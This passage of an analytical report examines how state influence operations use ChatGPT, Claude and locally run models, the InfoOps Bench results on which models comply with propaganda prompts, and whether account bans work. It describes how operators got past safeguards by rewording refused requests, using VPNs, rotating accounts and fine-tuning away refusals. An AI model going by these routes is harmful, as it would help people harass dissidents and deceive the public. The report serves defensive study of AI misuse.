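Several of these operations used ChatGPT for paperwork, and the February user's status reports are one example. Members of "Sneer Review" had ChatGPT write a performance review listing the steps they had taken to set up and run the operation, along with an essay on how public security officers should cultivate self-discipline. Rybar's main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients and to edit a proposal for an election interference team in Africa. That user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

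A well-written proposal may help a contractor more than a police officer, because a client who likes it can pay for the whole campaign. OpenAI could not find activity in Africa that matched Rybar's proposals, so it isn't clear that anyone bought them.

Better-written reports can make an organisation less effective. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the "Dark Clark" operatives used ChatGPT extensively to write reports to their superiors. According to Lautman, some of these reports exaggerated the operatives' successes or credited them with events they had nothing to do with. A superior who believes such a report may put more money into methods that don't work.

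### Does reach depend on the text or the account?

The operations that did best could reach people without depending on new fake accounts. OpenAI assigned the ratings in the table, using the Breakout Scale from 1 to 6.

| Operation | Main known uses of ChatGPT | Way to reach people | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sneer Review", China | Comments, internal documents | Accounts on TikTok and X, many of them new | 25,000 likes on two videos, partly or mostly fake | Low 3 at most |
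| "Fish Food" (Rybar), Russia | Posts and comments | Established X and Telegram accounts | 57 to over 150,000 views within one batch | High 3 |
| "No Bell", probably Russia | Long articles, posts | African news sites | Articles published, few followers on its own pages | Low 4 |
| "Trolling Stone", several countries | Articles, comments | Argentine news sites, fake Facebook pages | Articles published, single-digit responses on Facebook | Low 4 |
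| "Data Center Bandwagon", China | Comments, images, code | Probably fake X accounts | Little authentic engagement | No separate rating |
| "Tech and Tariffs", China | Comments, cartoons | Probably fake X accounts | Little or none | 1 |
| "Dark Clark", Russia | Internal reports | A front organisation, local staff, news outlets | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |
| Iranian journalists | Articles, pitches, comments | About a dozen news outlets | Nearly 100 articles, few reactions | 4 |

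This result comes partly from how the scale is defined. An operation reaches Category 4 when mainstream media carry its material, so one article on a regional news site can give an operation a higher rating than a tweet that 150,000 people saw. "Trolling Stone" may also have had no government behind it, since it defended a private individual and included a commercial operator in Pakistan.

Even so, "Dark Clark" is hard to describe as a success for AI writing. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They set up a research centre under an invented director, Mia Clark, and paid real researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.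 The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research.

The operatives also posed as education officials and wrote to schools in Peru, instructing them to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda presents as proof that Ukraine is a Nazi state. According to the operatives, some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one, as Lautman describes. A chatbot can write an official-looking email, but these stories depended on teachers following the instructions.

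OpenAI traced six "Fish Food" tweets to a single ChatGPT prompt. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

The first tweet therefore had about 2,600 times as many views as the second (150,000 ÷ 57), and its account had about 730 times as many followers (600,000 ÷ 827). If views rose in proportion to followers, the follower counts would explain a factor of 730 and leave a factor of about 3.6 unexplained. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to divide the gap is on a logarithmic scale, where followers would account for about 84 percent of it.

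The large account got about one view for every four followers, and the small one got about one for every 15. At the large account's rate, the small account's tweet would have had roughly 207 views instead of 57. Better wording could not plausibly have closed the rest of the gap in views.

OpenAI concluded that how many people saw each tweet probably depended more on the account's follower count than on the text being AI-generated. This is a reasonable guess, but two tweets are poor evidence for it. They were the best and worst of six, so the gap between them exaggerates the typical difference. Their texts differed, so one may have been more interesting. The larger account may also have posted at a better hour or had help from other accounts. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so two tweets can't establish whether views rise in proportion to followers.

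Evidence from the later campaigns suggests that coordinated replies and reposts can get a post seen even when the account has few followers. The six tiny accounts that attacked Trump with help from other fake accounts got about 300 views per follower or more, compared with a quarter of a view per follower for Rybar's large account.

OpenAI could improve the evidence by publishing view counts for the other four tweets and follower counts for the accounts that posted them, along with typical figures for human-written posts from the same accounts. The human-written posts matter most for measuring added capability, because ChatGPT wrote all the tweets in the batch, and comparing them with each other can't show whether a person would have written better or worse ones. The batch does establish that chatbot text doesn't attract an audience on its own.

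### How large are the gains overall?

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) argues that AI adds little capability to state influence operations. The two Graphika researchers reviewed nine campaigns, most of them linked to Russia or China, and concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but quality remained low and real audiences limited. They also concluded that earlier predictions of more sophisticated and convincing operations had been largely overstated.

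Documented state influence operations often make obvious mistakes. CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes published its instructions to the AI in the middle of an article. Spamouflage used artificial newsreaders whose lips didn't match their words. A Chinese network that disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN as independent news left the CGTN logo on some of the pictures.

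The review can cover only campaigns that someone has caught, and a site with a chatbot's instructions in its headlines is easier to catch than a careful one. The evidence that these campaigns reach small audiences is also more mixed than the review's conclusion suggests. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with artificial voices, collected 120 million views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these views because the videos drew few genuine comments. Some of the views may well have been fake, but many people watch videos without commenting. They also mention that a French government agency credited CopyCop with very high visibility, even though its posts got minimal engagement.

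*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for a larger gain. It examined one propaganda outlet, DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news source. The study compared the site's articles from before and after it began using generative AI. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

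This is close to a direct measurement of added capability, because the site's earlier articles show what its operators could do with their previous methods. After the switch, they produced more propaganda of about the same quality. The site may have changed in other ways at the same time, such as by hiring staff, and a single outlet may not be typical. The study measured the site's output and how persuasive it was to readers recruited by the researchers, but not how many people visited the site on their own.

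An earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), compared AI with human propagandists more directly. Americans read either articles from covert foreign campaigns or articles on the same themes by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. About 24 percent of people who had read nothing agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original articles and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's. GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals when a person improved the instructions or threw out the weakest articles.

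GPT-3 was crude by the standards of 2026, so a current model might do better than the human writers. But persuasive text doesn't make an operation successful unless enough people see it. An article that wins over 20 in every 100 readers would persuade 20,000 people if 100,000 read it. The most-watched video in the October campaign against Takaichi had four views, so at the same rate it would have persuaded less than one person.

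The experiments and Graphika's cases therefore conflict less than they seem to. The experiments show that chatbots can do a propagandist's writing at lower cost, but in Graphika's cases writing was seldom what held the propagandists back. Operations that already have readers, such as DCWeekly or a state broadcaster, should gain more than a police unit with new accounts, because they can give those readers more to read.

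Newer models haven't visibly changed the pattern. OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier. OpenAI sells the models, so it has an interest in finding that they add little. But Graphika had reached a similar view from public posts a year earlier, and OpenAI also gave "Dark Clark" the highest rating of any operation it had reported.

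Reports of much larger gains mostly concern hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a campaign against about 30 organisations. The result doesn't transfer easily to influence operations, because propagandists have to wait for strangers to take an interest and may never learn why they didn't. A hacking program doesn't need to persuade anyone, and it can test a password immediately and try another if the first fails.

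In 2025 Anthropic reported an influence operation that came closer to automating distribution. A commercial operator had used Claude to decide when about 100 fake accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. If models get better at managing fake accounts, they could help with distribution, which operators now struggle with.

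### Harassing one person

Intimidation doesn't require a large audience, so a chatbot's easily produced text can be useful for it even when it comes from an account with no followers. The evidence that AI adds little to propaganda therefore applies less to the kind of work the February user's colleagues specialised in.

The Baloch comments show how this could work. The 199 comments on one video achieve little as propaganda, but they could give the woman they targeted the impression that many people believe she appeared in a pornographic film. The network could produce them in two languages with very little labour. OpenAI doesn't report whether she saw the comments or what effect they had.

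Chatbots might also help state influence operations by holding conversations with targets. One of the Cambodian scams in OpenAI's February report paid for advertisements that sent young men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which found out what they wanted and passed them on to the next stage. Staff took over later with help from ChatGPT. By the scammers' account, they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. The Chinese teams claimed to have provoked Hui Bo into arguments so that they could report his replies. A chatbot could keep up such arguments all day with many people at once, but there is no evidence that the teams used one this way.

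Operators would still need accounts that platforms hadn't closed, and some models refuse to write personal attacks, as ChatGPT did when users asked for insults against Teacher Li. A chatbot can write threats, but the most frightening methods in the status reports required someone to act in person, such as by putting up posters outside the home of a dissident's parents.

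## Can locally run Chinese models replace ChatGPT?

Locally run Chinese models can probably replace ChatGPT for most of the writing that an influence operation needs. A downloaded model can draft short posts, translate them and tidy up a report, and its maker cannot see or stop this. But nobody has confirmed that the banned user's colleagues relied on such models. Other Chinese operators have kept using ChatGPT, even though they could have downloaded the same models for free.

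### Which models did the user name?

The user's monthly report, which OpenAI could not confirm, named DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, which suits analysis and planning. Qwen2.5 is a family of general-purpose language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. YOLOv8 is an image tool that doesn't produce text, so it can't replace ChatGPT for editing or planning. It also isn't Chinese, which fits OpenAI's description of the local models as "especially (but not exclusively) Chinese".

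The names don't show how capable the teams' models were, because an official could truthfully report having tried "DeepSeek-R1" after testing either the full version or one of the much smaller ones DeepSeek also released. The full version has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and needs a server with several specialised chips. The smallest has 1.5 billion and runs on an ordinary laptop, but is far less capable.

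The claim is plausible, because other users in China have worked on similar systems. One had ChatGPT debug the code for a monitoring tool called "Peer Review". According to OpenAI, the code most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by the American company Meta, and ran it through Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own machine. The user also mentioned Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model. OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone had deployed the tool.

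### What changes when a model runs locally?

When someone runs a downloaded model locally, its maker has no account to ban or log to read. If the February user had polished the status reports with a local copy of Qwen2.5, the text would have stayed on police machines. OpenAI would still have seen the plan against Takaichi that ChatGPT refused to help with, but not the later report that the campaign had gone ahead.

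The operator can also change the model. A model refuses requests because its developer trained it to, and the results of that training are stored in its parameters. Someone who has the parameters can train the model further on examples of obedient answers until it mostly stops refusing, or download an "uncensored" version that someone else has already altered. ChatGPT users don't have access to its parameters, so they can only reword a refused request.

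The best-documented switch to locally run models is by CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identifies two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that the network was likely using to write articles instead of relying on Western AI services. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the equipment. In 2025 the network also added articles in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

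The local models don't seem to have made CopyCop much more effective, though. Recorded Future counts them among "marginal improvements" to the network's methods. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten news. The company thinks CopyCop has a significant impact, but attributes it to targeted material, such as deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers, which websites and pro-Russian influencers promote. The articles were mostly filler to make the sites look like news outlets, and a small, free model was good enough for that.

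### Are Chinese models more willing to write propaganda?

Some Chinese models will write state propaganda, but willingness varies more between individual companies than between China and the West. The best evidence comes from *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models will write social media posts that spread such propaganda.

The test takes its claims from a system that monitors about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts the claims, removes duplicates and scores how harmful each would be if many people believed it. Every week the researchers take 50 of the more harmful claims and use four different prompts to ask each model to promote them. In the simplest prompt, they just ask for a social media post. In the most elaborate, they tell the model to act as a news influencer or an advocacy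 campaigner. None of the prompts mentions propaganda or where the claim came from.

Another model then judges the answers. An answer counts as compliant if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse, but not if the tested model refuses or removes most of the harmful content. The judge's ratings matched those of human raters about 92 percent of the time. The table gives the results for July 2026.

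| Maker | Models tested | Compliant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (United States) | 3 | 9.0–13.2% |
| Moonshot (China) | 1 | 25.3% |
| OpenAI (United States) | 3 | 44.5–53.6% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2 | 61.7–66.6% |
| Google (United States) | 3 | 63.8–78.3% |
| Meta (United States) | 1 | 66.5% |
| Z.ai (China) | 1 | 75.6% |
| Mistral (France) | 3 | 87.9–90.7% |

An operator who switched from OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's would see compliance rise by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the models. The gain is modest because OpenAI's models already complied about half the time. Switching to Moonshot's Kimi K3 would reduce compliance. The three most compliant models in the test were French, and they invented extra details in more than 60 percent of their answers.

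Political censorship explains part of the Chinese models' reluctance. The researchers also asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts and 50 accurate statements critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the uncontroversial requests but only 18 percent of the critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance fell from 88 to 24 percent, partly because Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts. A downloaded copy of Kimi would not have that filter. Z.ai's model complied with both sets at nearly the same rate.

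This censorship doesn't hinder someone writing posts that praise the Communist Party. It could be a nuisance for a police analyst who needs a dissident's posts translated or summarised, because those posts are full of forbidden subjects. The test covered only writing posts, so it doesn't show whether the models would refuse to translate or summarise such material.

It also leaves out the models that matter most here, DeepSeek-R1 and every version of Qwen. Quelle and colleagues tested each model in its standard form through an online service. They used only English and suspect that models comply more often in other languages. They also did not ask for help with a campaign plan, which ChatGPT refused to give the February user. Further training can remove most of the remaining refusals, so for an operator willing to alter a downloaded model, the scores are closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

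### Are local models good enough?

The best downloadable ("open-weight") models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how much earlier a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368 by then. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

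However, a police unit may not be able to run the best open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a common way to save memory, it takes up 1,500 gigabytes and would need 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A similarly compressed 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop.

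The models the user named were also getting old. Raschka calculates that R1 was 130 days behind closed models when it came out in January 2025, and a model that isn't updated falls another day behind every day. OpenAI doesn't date the monthly report, but if the teams were still using the full R1 at the end of October 2025, about 280 days after its release, closed models had reached the same level about 410 days earlier.

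A gap of that size matters much less for writing short political posts than for programming. Readers found articles by GPT-3, a model far weaker than R1, nearly as persuasive as real propaganda.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models can do this work. He took four models that can run on ordinary hardware and gave them descriptions of eight political characters, such as an aggressive and sarcastic supporter of the far right. Each model answered 180 Reddit discussions as each character, replying once to the original post and once to a counterargument, which produced 11,520 replies in all. The models stayed in character well, and the character description affected the replies more than the choice of model did. If that holds in general, an operator who loses one model can give the same instructions to another and get similar posts.

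The experiment is weakened by its grading, since a Qwen model scored all the replies, including Qwen's own. It also measured whether the models stayed in character, not whether they convinced anyone. For evidence on persuasion, Olejnik cites other researchers who gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters extra training and found that it matched or beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, in several settings.

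The user chose ChatGPT mainly for editing status reports, which is one of the easiest tasks to move to a local model. The reports were probably in Chinese, which DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models handle well, and a superior who wants a monthly tally is unlikely to notice the difference. A better model matters more for long articles, which have to satisfy an editor, and for code that manages dozens of accounts, which has to work. It might also help with idiomatic Japanese, given the campaign's clumsy first hashtag, though nobody knows whether a model or a person wrote it.

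### Who supplies these systems?

A provincial police team can buy a finished system from a Chinese company instead of setting up a model itself. The best documented of these companies is GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal documents, which the university has since published as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

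The documents describe a system that collects posts from social media, builds psychological profiles of users and creates fake personas to talk to them. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy made these personas with tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model, and that the targets were in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An essay by the Vanderbilt researchers in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) adds that GoLaxy's public AI platform works with DeepSeek-R1 and supercomputers from Sugon, a Chinese firm that had invested in the company. GoLaxy therefore seems to have built on one of the models the banned user named.

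It is less clear how well the system works. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes an "AI persona army" already operating in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied everything, although parts of its website disappeared after The New York Times asked for comment. Ohlberg (2026) is more sceptical in *Outsourcing Influence*, a report for the German Marshall Fund think tank. She notes that researchers found that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and not yet running sophisticated campaigns. The company had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, each persona had to post from a single device with a stable internet address, which makes a large network expensive.

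Ohlberg's reading is more convincing. A company that wants government contracts has more reason to make its system sound impressive than to invent difficulties with Facebook. GoLaxy would still have those difficulties if it replaced R1 with the best model available, because they concern accounts and devices.

GoLaxy is one of many such suppliers. According to Ohlberg, public security bureaus, courts, hospitals and even tax offices routinely buy software that monitors public opinion, often from local firms, and some suppliers also offer systems for managing paid or volunteer commenters. One company's product is mainly designed to supervise staff, simplify their tasks and evaluate their performance. Most of these systems still depend on people. Ohlberg expects language models such as R1 to help most with work abroad, since suppliers have trouble finding staff with good foreign-language skills.

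The banned user's teams may have come across DeepSeek as a feature of something their bureau had bought. This is a guess, and no public evidence connects GoLaxy or any other supplier to the user's province.

### Why do operators still use ChatGPT?

If local models are free, private and good enough, it is odd that Chinese operators keep using ChatGPT. Olejnik argued in 2025 that a covert operation can't safely depend on someone else's servers, because the owner may discover its aims and targets. OpenAI discovered both in the February user's case. Yet the two groups exposed in June 2026 also used ChatGPT, a choice that OpenAI called "ironic" and could not explain.

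The simplest guess is that the network used ChatGPT for convenience. ChatGPT needs a VPN and a browser, whereas a local model needs hardware and someone to maintain it. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, found that even these enthusiasts turned to closed models for efficiency. But they are hobbyists. A police officer may find local models easier to use with an IT department's help, or harder if getting access requires paperwork.

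Cost is an unlikely explanation. One member of the forum calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 from the cheapest online provider. The unit that claimed 50,000 posts would have needed about 5 million tokens if each post took 100. At those rates, the posts would have cost about one cent at home or 25 cents online. ChatGPT is more expensive than the cheapest provider, but even at 100 times that provider's price, the total would have been about $25.

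The June groups may have wanted features that their local models lacked. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor the Qwen2.5 language models can generate images, and the groups asked for cartoons as well as short comments in English. ChatGPT supplied both. This wouldn't explain why the February user turned to ChatGPT, since that user mainly wanted documents edited.

That user may have had a more personal reason for choosing ChatGPT. A locally run model doesn't send prompts to its developer, but whoever runs the server can record them. An official who wanted help making weak results look respectable might have preferred that a foreign company see the drafts rather than the office's own administrators. Or the user may have had no access to the local models because only a technical team had tested them.

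Operators may also not have expected to be caught, or not have cared, if a new account was easy to get.

Chinese operators' use of ChatGPT may be less common than it appears, because OpenAI can find only the operators who use its models. If 20 units had switched to Qwen and one had stayed with ChatGPT, OpenAI's reports would describe only the one that stayed. The June cases show that some Chinese operators still prefer ChatGPT for some tasks, but not how many have stopped using it.

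An operator can also use both. The "Peer Review" user sought ChatGPT's help with code that ran on Llama, so ChatGPT was a tool for building a system that OpenAI could not see. A unit could sensibly keep its surveillance data on its own machines and use ChatGPT for programming, cartoons or English. The February user instead gave ChatGPT the secret reports, which is much harder to explain.

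## What can banning accounts achieve?

A ban cuts a user off from one company's models until that user opens another account. Here, the ban took an editing tool away from one official. OpenAI reported no sign that it affected the network's staff, its social media accounts or the models the network ran on its own machines. OpenAI hurt the network far more by reading the user's documents and publishing what was in them, which it could have done without a ban.

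### How does a ban work?

OpenAI says it detects, investigates, disrupts and exposes influence operations. It also sometimes passes leads to other companies or to governments. It has explained only some of these steps for the February case.

| Step | What OpenAI has disclosed about this case |
|---|---|
| Detection | Nothing |
| Investigation | Searches for the hashtags, names and website the user mentioned, some of them in late November 2025 |
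| Closing the account | It closed one account, on an unknown date |
| Sharing leads | Nothing |
| Publication | Ten pages in the report of 25 February 2026 |

AI companies can find such users with the help of outside information. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell", which planted articles in African news outlets, after Meta gave it a lead. In October 2025, OpenAI described a ChatGPT account whose email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages, so security research can point to a user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic whom the company found after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

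Any of these routes could have led OpenAI to the user exposed in February. The most obvious trigger is the request to plan a smear campaign, which software could flag more easily than a request to tidy a report. But if that request was flagged in mid-October, OpenAI left the account open for at least two more weeks. If OpenAI's own software caught the user, it may also catch other officials who behave the same way, but if OpenAI relied on a lucky tip, its chances of finding the next one are hard to judge. OpenAI has a good reason not to explain how it found the user, since operators who knew what had given the user away could avoid doing the same.

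Investigators also have to work out which accounts are linked. In its investigations of Chinese surveillance, Anthropic used shared infrastructure to trace a second group of accounts to one operator. It also saw users in two other cases connect through the same commercial VPN exit. OpenAI banned a single account in February and hasn't said whether it looked for other accounts among the user's colleagues.

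X had the most to gain from a private tip, because the user claimed that false complaints had led X to restrict Hui Bo's account. OpenAI's investigators saw that restriction on 29 November. If nobody contacted X before the report came out, X learned of the alleged complaints almost three months later. OpenAI may have told X privately, but it hasn't said so.

### What did this ban change?

The ban stops the user from polishing reports with that account, and nobody has identified any other effect. Even if nobody else took over the editing, the only change would be that superiors received less polished reports about the same work.

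Nobody has published a comparison of the network before and after the ban. The larger campaigns against Takaichi in early 2026 can't be used to make one, because OpenAI hasn't said when the ban happened and researchers haven't linked those campaigns to the user's unit.

A ban should achieve most when it removes help that an operator still needs and can't easily find elsewhere. Anthropic describes a much better target for a ban, a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic but was trying to recruit informants in Syria who had access to Uyghur armed units. Claude wrote the approaches in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they came in, and played the part of an expert who checked the deception for mistakes. Editing a monthly report can wait a day, but an operator who lost the account halfway through one of these conversations would need a replacement before the target grew suspicious.

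A ban can also come too late. According to Anthropic, a consultant probably based in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The service ran the platform on its own computers with a local model, so closing the account ended Claude's engineering help but didn't shut down the platform. OpenAI couldn't take back the reports ChatGPT had already edited, either.

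Unlike a refusal, a ban prevents the user from simply asking again. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to bring under control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Relying on refusals alone would have left both users free to continue.

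### Ways round a ban

The February user had presumably already got past the block on users in China, probably with a VPN. The two Chinese groups that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 also used VPNs. Opening a new account may also require a new email address and a foreign phone number, but these aren't hard to get. Anthropic found that Iranian propagandists had registered Claude accounts this way and then repeatedly told the chatbot where they were and which institution they worked for.

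An operator who spreads work across many accounts loses very little when a company closes one. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake news in Bengali, using a program that requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, an average of three to four per account. It banned the accounts and expects the operator to try again.

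There are several documented cases of banned users coming back:

- **"Stop News":** OpenAI banned accounts behind this Russian operation in 2024. By October 2025, OpenAI had caught it using ChatGPT again, for the same websites posing as African and British news outlets.
- **"A2Z":** OpenAI disrupted this operation in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude that OpenAI linked to the same actor. It isn't clear whether the actor moved to Claude because of the ban or was already using both.
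- **A Kenyan campaign:** OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its platform. Anthropic then found an operator who was using Claude to write batches of 50 tweets, many of them praising Kenya's energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices.
- **Alibaba:** Anthropic says the company used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. This was not an influence operation, but it shows how little bans may trouble an organisation that keeps enough accounts in reserve.

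Nobody has reported that the February user returned. The list is biased towards people whom the companies recognised when they returned, so it can't show how many gave up or came back unnoticed.

Keeping one user off ChatGPT doesn't protect the network's targets if other offices and contractors have orders to watch them. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that other Chinese operators had asked ChatGPT for insults against Teacher Li. In September, Anthropic reported that Chinese users doing security work had monitored Li's account, and that a city's cyber police had used Claude to produce daily reports on sensitive incidents. Nobody has connected these users with the February official.

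The other way to get around a ban is to switch models, but a hosted Chinese model may be less private than it looks. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic judged that one of the customers was likely affiliated with the Chinese military. If a police officer had switched from ChatGPT to Kimi's online service to avoid American investigators, those investigators might therefore still have seen his or her requests.

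### How much can bans raise the cost?

Writing about the case in OpenAI's newsletter, Baker asked whether democratic societies would adapt fast enough to "raise the costs" of this kind of repression. A ban makes the repression harder to carry out, but how much harder depends mostly on how quickly the company acts.

Bans are only a minor nuisance to an operator if they take months. Suppose a new account takes two hours to set up. If the company closes it after eight hours of use, the operator spends a fifth of the time (2 ÷ 10) setting up accounts. If the account lasts four months, or about 680 working hours, the share falls to 0.3 percent. The February user may have kept access to ChatGPT for as long as four months after asking for help with the smear campaign.

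Companies can use what they learn from one banned account to catch the next one sooner. Anthropic builds detectors for what it calls behavioural signatures, the habits that an operator carries from one account to another. The Bangladeshi program's fixed batches would make a good signature. So would the February user's odd term, "cyber special operations", if it turned up in a new account. But OpenAI published the term in both Chinese and English, which warned the user to avoid it.

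Bans might also push operators towards weaker tools. These would do worse at hard tasks, such as writing reliable software or keeping up a conversation in a dialect the operator doesn't speak, but almost as well at short posts and office documents. Judging by Quelle and colleagues' tests, an operator who loses one hosted model has plenty of others to try.

### What did the exposure add?

OpenAI read the user's conversations, closed the account and published its findings. Closing the account took away the user's editing tool. Everything the public learned came from the published findings, and publishing them would probably have made the user stop logging in even if the account had stayed open.

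Nimmo told reporters that the operation had "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios. The official revealed it by accident, as Lyngaas wrote. The status reports showed outsiders how a provincial team says it works, and they could compare that account with the American charges of 2023. The reports also partly corroborated what dissidents had been alleging for years. Other companies could search for the hashtags and check whether thousands of complaints against one critic had come from the same people.

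These benefits depend on others acting on the information, and there is little public evidence so far that they have. For example, describing false complaints won't get anyone's account restrictions lifted until a platform investigates.

Exposure is also hard to repeat, because after OpenAI closed the account, it could no longer see the unit's activity unless the user or a colleague returned to ChatGPT.

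### Ban at once or keep watching?

A company that finds such a user has to choose between stopping the help immediately and learning more. In the February case, the best evidence arrived in the two weeks after ChatGPT refused the request about Takaichi in mid-October. If OpenAI had closed the account right after that request, it would never have received the status report with the "right-wing symbiont" hashtag. Investigators would have had a draft plan and no good way to find out whether anyone had carried it out.

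It isn't known whether OpenAI waited on purpose. It may simply not have noticed the user until later.

Waiting to ban an account also has drawbacks. The user keeps getting help, and the company reads about the harassment of real people as it happens. Letting that continue for the sake of better research is hard to defend unless the company passes on what it learns to someone who can act, such as the platform receiving false complaints.

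Anthropic argues for acting early. It can sometimes see an operation before the public does, because operators use Claude to plan and build it. One example is a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X. Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before the sites could build a real audience. But the disruption was not very early. The agency registered the sites in mid-2025, Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, and the sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Few real people seem to have read them, but many operations fail to find readers anyway, so the ban may not be the reason.

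Whether to ban an account immediately or watch it first depends on how the person is using the model. The operator in Syria was using Claude to deceive specific people who could have come to serious harm, so every extra day of access was dangerous. The official in the February case mostly used ChatGPT to tidy prose, and the documents identified people whom OpenAI or a platform could have tried to protect. Watching that account for a few weeks was probably worthwhile, provided someone used the information.

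A middle course is for the model to stop helping while the account stays open. OpenAI's refusal in October had this effect, intentionally or not, though repeated refusals might have driven the user away.

### Will operators stop confiding in chatbots?

Operators learn from public reports what gave their colleagues away, and they have clearly responded to some of it. When "Stop News" returned, it made far fewer AI images. OpenAI quotes VIGINUM, a French government agency, which found that the use of such images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published reports on them. Scammers and propagandists have also asked ChatGPT to leave out its telltale em dashes.

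These changes hide the use of AI from readers but not from the company that runs the model, and operators have been much slower to protect themselves from that company. The Chinese performance reviews GBH reported on had been public knowledge since June 2025, yet less than five months later the February user was pasting status reports into ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny describes a claim by Russian operators about an action in May 2026, so those operators were still using ChatGPT to write reports to a superior after OpenAI exposed that user.

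The Chinese work reports in OpenAI's June 2026 publication are weaker evidence. OpenAI doesn't date them, and some of the related activity on X began in late 2025, so the operators may have uploaded the reports before the February case became public.

One likely reason for the carelessness is that the people who write reports write them for their bosses and may never read an American company's threat research. Operators who learned the lesson would have moved their paperwork to places AI companies can't see.

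The user's own organisation may have learned more from the February report than anyone else did. OpenAI withheld the user's name and province but printed details from internal documents. Superiors who had received those documents could probably work out who wrote them. If the security services then punished the user or banned American chatbots in their offices, OpenAI would lose this source of information while the campaigns continued.

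### Which other measures reach the network?

Banning ChatGPT accounts affects only some of the network's writing. The network also needs people, accounts to post from, somewhere to post and targets it can reach, so other measures have to deal with these and with the rest of the writing.

| Measure | What it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Closing ChatGPT accounts | Editing, text, images and code from one company | Other accounts and models |
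| Removing social media accounts | Distribution | Operators can open more |
| Sharing leads between companies | Links between tools and accounts | Someone has to act on the lead |
| Warning targets | The effect of a threat or deception | Investigators may not know who the target is |
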